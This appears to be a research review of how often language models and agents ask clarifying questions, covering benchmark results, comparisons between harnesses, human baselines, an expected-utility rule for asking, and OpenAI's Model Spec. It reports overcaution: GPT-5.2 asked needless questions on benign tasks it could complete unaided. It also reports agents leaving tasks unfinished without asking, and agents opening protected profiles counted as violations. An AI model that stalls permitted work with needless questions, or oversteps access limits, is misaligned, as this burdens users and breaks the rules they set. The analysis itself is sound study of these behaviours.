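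The low rate for missing goals is the clearest evidence of under-asking. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version without a goal includes the file's location and a list of what the agent mustn't open, but not what to do with the file. An agent can do little with such a request except ask, yet across all the tasks with missing goals, fewer than a third of runs contained a question. Some agents stopped without asking. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at 141 GLM-5.3 runs on tasks with missing goals. In 112 of those runs, the model left the task unfinished without breaking any rules, and in 57 of those 112 it didn't ask a question.

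The results for missing constraints are harder to interpret. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with missing constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seems useful. An agent that then opens a protected profile without asking permission isn't necessarily showing bad judgement, because it is doing what the request suggests, but the evaluation still counts this as a violation. The researchers' instructions for creating these versions allowed such suggestions, so the problem may affect other tasks too.

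### The same model in different software

Huang and colleagues ran every model in four harnesses. A harness is the software that assembles a model's instructions, presents its tools and carries out its actions. The table gives the share of runs that included a question, averaged over the six altered versions.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
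| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked clarifying questions almost 16 times as often in the NullClaw harness as in OpenClaw on the same tasks. With ambiguous context, its ask rate was 63.9% in NullClaw and 1.4% in OpenClaw. A model's ask rate in one harness can therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

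Most of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw, where the five models' ask rate averaged 26.6%, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Without NullClaw, the average ask rate varied more between models than between harnesses. But GPT-5.6 Sol asked most often in OpenClaw, where the other models asked least on average. The experiment compares whole harnesses, so it doesn't show which feature of NullClaw encourages questions.

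If answers had been available, NullClaw's success rate would have risen from 19.9% to an estimated 36.0%, passing Codex's, which would have risen from 22.2% to 29.6%. A harness that scores lower in tests without replies could therefore still be more useful to people who answer its questions.

The harness may also explain some of the differences in LHAW. Sonnet 4.5 asked far more often on MCP-Atlas than on SWE-Bench Pro, but LHAW used different harnesses for the two collections as well as different tasks. A comparison of a model before and after preference tuning would therefore need to keep the harness fixed.

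### Medical, scientific and maths questions

Models also ask too few clarifying questions outside agent tasks. *When and What to Ask* introduces AskBench, a benchmark made by removing details from existing questions on medicine, science, maths and general reasoning. One original question asks for a diagnosis of a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, based on his heart tracing. The altered version says only that a patient has chest pain. Another language model plays the user, and the tested model must answer by its third turn.

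Of the questions they answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the missing details beforehand for 12.4%, GPT-4.1 for 11.8% and Qwen2.5-7B for 21.4%. These figures don't measure how often the models asked, because a model that asked about three of four missing details would get no credit. Some of the details can't have been essential, since Gemini still answered 56.7% of the altered questions correctly, compared with an average of about 93% on the four original collections.

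The same researchers measured how often models asked questions on a small set of tasks from IN3, whose instructions are mostly vague. The published percentages are consistent with 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. If those counts are right, Gemini asked about two of the vague tasks, GPT-4.1 about three and Qwen about 11. None asked about a clear task. Qwen, the smallest model, asked most often, so a stronger model isn't necessarily more likely to ask.

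A stricter version of the test reserves the first turn for clarifying questions. Under this rule, Gemini asked questions on 12 of the 17 vague tasks and GPT-4.1 on 11. But when given 400 AskBench questions that contained false claims instead of missing details, Gemini still answered 387 in the first turn.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, removed one necessary fact from each of 1,368 school-level maths problems. They prompted models to answer if they could and otherwise to ask the user for what was missing. Their "request ratio" is the share of problems on which a model's first response asks for information. It gives an ask rate for the incomplete problems and a needless-ask rate for the complete ones.

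| Model | Incomplete problems | Incomplete problems with an irrelevant detail added | Complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.75% | 1.15% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 0.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.06% | 59.08% | 0.68% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 57.75% | 29.59% | 0.08% |

The smaller models almost never asked clarifying questions, although they were prompted to. The test problems may understate how often models notice a missing fact, because the researchers dropped any that DeepSeek-V3 solved too easily after asking. They did this to avoid wording such as "some red balls", which makes it obvious that a number is missing.

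Qwen3-8B asked less often when it reasoned at length before responding. Thinking made the model more reluctant to ask, raising its criterion from about 0.9 to 1.5. It remained about as good at telling complete problems from incomplete ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2 without thinking and 3.4 with it. The exact values are uncertain because they depend on only about nine needless questions without thinking and one with it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the model reasoned for a long time about an incomplete problem and then gave a wrong answer instead of asking.

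The same model can therefore ask much more or less often without further training. Further training can also raise the rate, as in the experiments that rewarded asking. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-8B model asked for clarification on about 99% of the incomplete problems in either mode, but also on about 5% of the complete ones.

### Needless questions

Some recent models also ask too many questions. In LHAW, a language model reviewed the attempts that contained questions for mistakes in how the agent had asked. It found excessive or unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, compared with 8–22% for the other four models. It also found that GPT-5.2 had asked too little in 21% of its attempts, for example by missing a critical detail. In the database conversations that Dutta and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 often asked several questions but not the one that mattered.

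The reviewer criticized the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of those attempts, mostly because the agent asked several questions in one message. This criticism is debatable, since a busy user might prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

GPT-5.2's questions about benign tasks are better evidence that it asks too much. On the benign tasks from TheAgentCompany, it succeeded about 91% of the time with no user to ask, yet it asked in 58% of attempts when a user was available. When it had to write a plan first, it succeeded every time without a user but asked in 88% of attempts with one. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 15 benign tasks. Ask rates for tasks with complete instructions would be a more direct test, but LHAW doesn't report them.

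AM-Bench included both complete and incomplete tasks. On the complete ones, agents running in NullClaw asked questions 6.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other harnesses, so they asked needlessly at least 6.3% of the time. Some of NullClaw's higher ask rate on incomplete tasks may therefore come from a general tendency to ask. But the gap on incomplete tasks was 17 points, so its agents did respond to missing information.

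Training on AskBench's rewards also led Qwen2.5-7B to ask needless questions. Before this training, the model answered all eight clear IN3 tasks directly. One trained version asked clarifying questions on three of those tasks and on 16 of the 17 vague ones. Another, trained to correct false claims, asked them on four of the clear tasks and all 17 vague ones.

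## How often people ask, and when a question is worth its cost

A low ask rate is a fault only if a better assistant would ask more. We can judge this by looking at how often people ask when they do similar work, or by working out when a question is worth the user's time and effort. Developers also have views on how often their models should ask, so a model may ask rarely by design.

### People building in Minecraft

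*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared people and models using typed conversations from a two-player building game. The builder, the only player who can place blocks, has to make a structure that only the architect can see. The researchers used 100 conversations in which earlier annotators had marked the players' questions and any ambiguous references, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks has two ends.

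The players asked 182 clarification questions, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?" The paper reports these as 3.1% and 3.7% of utterances, but its count of 3,343 utterances would make them 5.4% and 6.5%.

People almost never asked about the ambiguous references. The researchers found a related clarification question near only one of the 40, of which 24 were to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world. Many needed no question. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly which blocks "that" covers. But guessing sometimes wasted effort. One builder, told to place a block on each side of "the previous one", guessed which block that was and then heard "not the one you just placed". People asked more often when an instruction left out something they needed for the task, such as block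 colour or orientation.

The researchers then had four models take over at the marked points. The last column below counts questions that addressed one of the 16 ambiguous references to the game world, as judged by one person.

| Builder | Questions asked | Questions about an ambiguous reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not comparable | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
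| Llama 2 13B, shown a worked example | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

Madge and colleagues conclude that models reverse the human pattern, asking more about ambiguous references and less about the task. The first finding rests on small numbers, since even Llama 3.3 asked about only five of the 16 references. The second is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers tested uncertainty about the task at points where a person had asked a question, so a model could match people there but not exceed them. The paper gives no separate count of the models' questions at those points, and in its printed examples the models asked about colour and orientation much as people had. The clearest difference is that people often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which the models didn't do.

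Under the builder's prompt, the models had to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and the required response format had a field for it. These results therefore don't measure how often models ask questions without being told to.

The paper also concludes that reasoning makes models ask more. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step raised the number of questions it asked by about 10%, and the worked example raised it further. But in that example, the architect asks for a red block on top of "the blue block" when there are three blue blocks, and the builder asks which one. Llama 2 may have copied the question rather than benefited from the reasoning. The paper also counts Llama 3.2 and 3.3 as reasoning models, although Meta released them as ordinary chat models. On incomplete maths problems, Qwen3-8B asked less often when it reasoned at length, so the effect probably depends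 on the model and the task.

### Users and assistants in chat logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often people and models clarify in real use. They took conversations with OpenAI's models from WildChat, a public collection, and from Bing Chat logs. They compared these with conversations from MultiWOZ, where one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels matched human labels reasonably well, with an average F1 of about 0.75.

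| Conversations | Assistant | User turns with a clarification | Assistant turns with a clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and Bing Chat | Language model | 6% | 2% |
| MultiWOZ | Person | 3% | 2% |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in that comparison are the models' own users, who have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. The clarification label also covers statements that clear up a misunderstanding, so some of the users' 6% may not be questions.

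According to the abstract, models also made follow-up requests sixteen times less often than people. The people are again users, and a user's "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants are human, users followed up only 1.7 times as often as assistants. Human assistants therefore seem to differ from models more in asking for further information than in clarifying what the user has said.

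People commonly ask clarifying questions in a few percent of their turns. Supporters in the emotional-support chats did so in about 3%. But these are shares of all turns, while an ask rate is the share of ambiguous requests that prompt a question. If a tenth of users' requests were ambiguous, an assistant that clarified in 2% of its turns could be clarifying a fifth of the ambiguous ones, far more than most models do on AmbigQA. Setting a target ask rate from human practice would therefore also require counting the ambiguous requests.

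How often users correct an assistant may be a better sign of whether it asks enough questions. Shaikh and colleagues report that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% of their turns with human assistants. The 18% may be too high, since they also report that corrections are less common than restarted conversations, which they put at 10.7% of sessions. Some corrections also follow mistakes that no question would have prevented. The researchers warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult.

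The models also gave more than the user asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The researchers see this as a substitute for clarifying, because a long answer may include what the user wanted. A long answer saves the user from answering a question but gives them more to read.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth 0. The model's best guess at the meaning is right with probability p, and it answers correctly whenever it has the right meaning. Answering directly is then worth p on average. If the model asks first, it answers correctly with probability q, which may be below 1 because the user's reply can be unclear or the model can misunderstand it. The question also costs the user c in time and attention, measured on the same scale, so asking is worth q − c. The model should ask when

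p < q − c.

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.2, asking is worth 0.75. If p = 0.8, answering directly is worth 0.8, so the model should answer. If p = 0.5, answering directly is worth 0.5, so it should ask. Asking is better whenever c is less than q − p, which is 0.15 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

Weighing a question this way predates language models. In work from 2000, Eric Horvitz and Tim Paek used expected utility to decide when a spoken-language system should clarify. Shaikh and colleagues, who include Horvitz, cite that work and suggest that decision theory could guide when models ask.

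The simple rule treats a wrong answer as merely useless, but an agent that deletes the wrong files does real damage. If a wrong answer costs the user L, answering directly is worth p − (1 − p)L and asking is worth q − (1 − q)L − c. The model should then ask when

(q − p)(1 + L) > c.

When p = 0.8, asking is the better choice once L exceeds one third. A guess with an 80% chance of being right is therefore good enough for answering a question about football statistics, but not for deleting files.

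A model can also answer and say what it assumed. Suppose a user who sees the wrong assumption can always correct it, at a cost d for reading the wrong answer and writing again, and then gets the right answer with probability q. Answering this way is worth

p + (1 − p)(q − d).

With d = 0.3 and q still 0.95, the value is 0.93 when p = 0.8 and about 0.83 when p = 0.5. Both are higher than the 0.75 from asking, even though a guess at p = 0.5 is right only half the time. At that p, asking first is better only if the penalty for a correction, d, is above 0.45. This is a good argument for stating assumptions when the answer is short and easy to correct. It doesn't apply when the user wouldn't notice the mistake or the action can't be undone. The Minecraft builders who placed blocks and asked "like that?" used much the same strategy, in a game where blocks are easy to move.

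Earlier experiments show roughly how much clarifying questions help. On AmbigQA, Zhang and colleagues' best-trained models asked about every question and scored about 12 F1 points higher than the fine-tuned models that answered directly. If F1 is a fair measure of value to the user, asking was worthwhile only if each clarifying question cost less than about 0.12. In LHAW, being able to ask raised the success of two agents by 32 points, so asking could be worthwhile there at a much higher cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked less in LHAW when told the user was busy, as the rule predicts.

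To follow the rule, a model needs a good estimate of p. If it estimates that its guess is 85% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, it will answer when it should ask. A low ask rate could therefore come from overconfidence about what users mean, even in a model with no bias against asking.

### Why a label of "ambiguous" can overstate the need to ask

Some of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions have one reading that nearly everyone would mean, so the "ambiguous" label implies only that p is below 1. With the costs above, though, asking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.75.

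Suppose that in 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, one reading is right nine times out of ten, and in the other 40, two readings are equally likely. A model that correctly asked only when no reading was clearly more likely would ask about 40, but anyone who treated its ask rate as a test score would conclude that it had missed 60. AmbigQA doesn't record how likely each reading is, so we don't know how often a model should ask about its questions. An ask rate near zero would be ideal only if almost every question had one dominant reading, or if stating an assumption worked well enough instead.

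Shaikh and colleagues tried to build a benchmark from what users did instead of a list of possible readings. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from a user's message alone, how the user's next message would continue the conversation. They then selected 1,740 first messages from WildChat for which the predictions were correct and most confident. The tested model should ask a clarifying question if the user was likely to correct or clarify something, ask a follow-up question if the user was likely to ask for more, and otherwise just respond.

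Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, almost always responded without asking a question. On average, they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question but asked the appropriate kind of question on only about 2% of the requests that needed one.

Some of the labels are a poor guide to when a question is worth asking. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing a clarifying question, although a list of common causes would help most people who ask it. A request to predict the result of a match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion has the same label, but its main problem is that the model lacks current information, which the user probably can't supply. Even when a user later clarifies, asking first wouldn't necessarily have been better, because the first answer may have been useful and the clarification quick to write.

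The predictions were also weak overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.61. The final labels are probably more reliable, because they come only from predictions that were confident and correct.

### OpenAI's instructions on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the first version, from May 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that by February 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

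The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains the policy in detail. It tells the model to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as the rule above does. The model should first look for the missing information in the context or in outside sources such as the web. Then, unless a wrong assumption would be too costly or the task is too ambiguous or difficult, it should usually attempt the request and say what further information would help. The document gives several examples:

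| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Name some popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester |
| Say who is on the roster of "the giants" | Ask which team or cover the possible teams, unless it already knows which one the user follows |
| Help write a Valentine's Day card to the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any memories to include |
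| Translate Python code to JavaScript and output only the code | Assume where the code will run and note the assumption in a comment |

OpenAI counts it as a violation to answer the Rochester request with only "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" It also counts it as a violation to assume, without any context, that the Giants request refers to the San Francisco team. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in terms of probability in the document, but one plausible reason is that no Giants team is as clear a first guess as Rochester, New York.

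The document also tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". The policy is more cautious for agents. For example, if a user asks the model to clean up their email, it should offer to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

OpenAI's Model Spec still favours stated assumptions after its revision on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities where it can and ask for clarification as needed.

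### How a policy could produce the same low ask rate

A model that followed this policy exactly would score badly on some tests of clarification. A benchmark would label the Rochester request ambiguous, but OpenAI wants the model to answer it. The answer invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, but it isn't phrased as a question, so a researcher counting clarifying questions might leave it out.

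A developer can build such a policy into a model by writing SFT examples that state an assumption and proceed, or by telling annotators to mark down questions that waste the user's time. The ask rate would then fall during SFT or preference tuning, as it would if the annotators themselves disliked questions. Even the preference labels could look the same if the policy came from the annotators' instructions. A drop in the ask rate therefore doesn't show whether the developer intended it.

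The two explanations predict different behaviour on some requests. A model that had learned OpenAI's policy would ask about the Giants or cover several teams, and would state its assumption about Rochester. If annotators preferred confident answers over clarifying questions, the model would probably pick one reading in both cases and might not mention any other. GPT-4.1 almost never asks a clarifying question on AmbigQA, which fits either explanation because OpenAI's policy also accepts an answer that covers the other readings or states an assumption.

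The published policy can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-002 asked no questions under its default prompt in 2022, before the first Model Spec appeared. OpenAI may, however, have given its annotators similar instructions in private. OpenAI also said in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the same about the 2026 revision.
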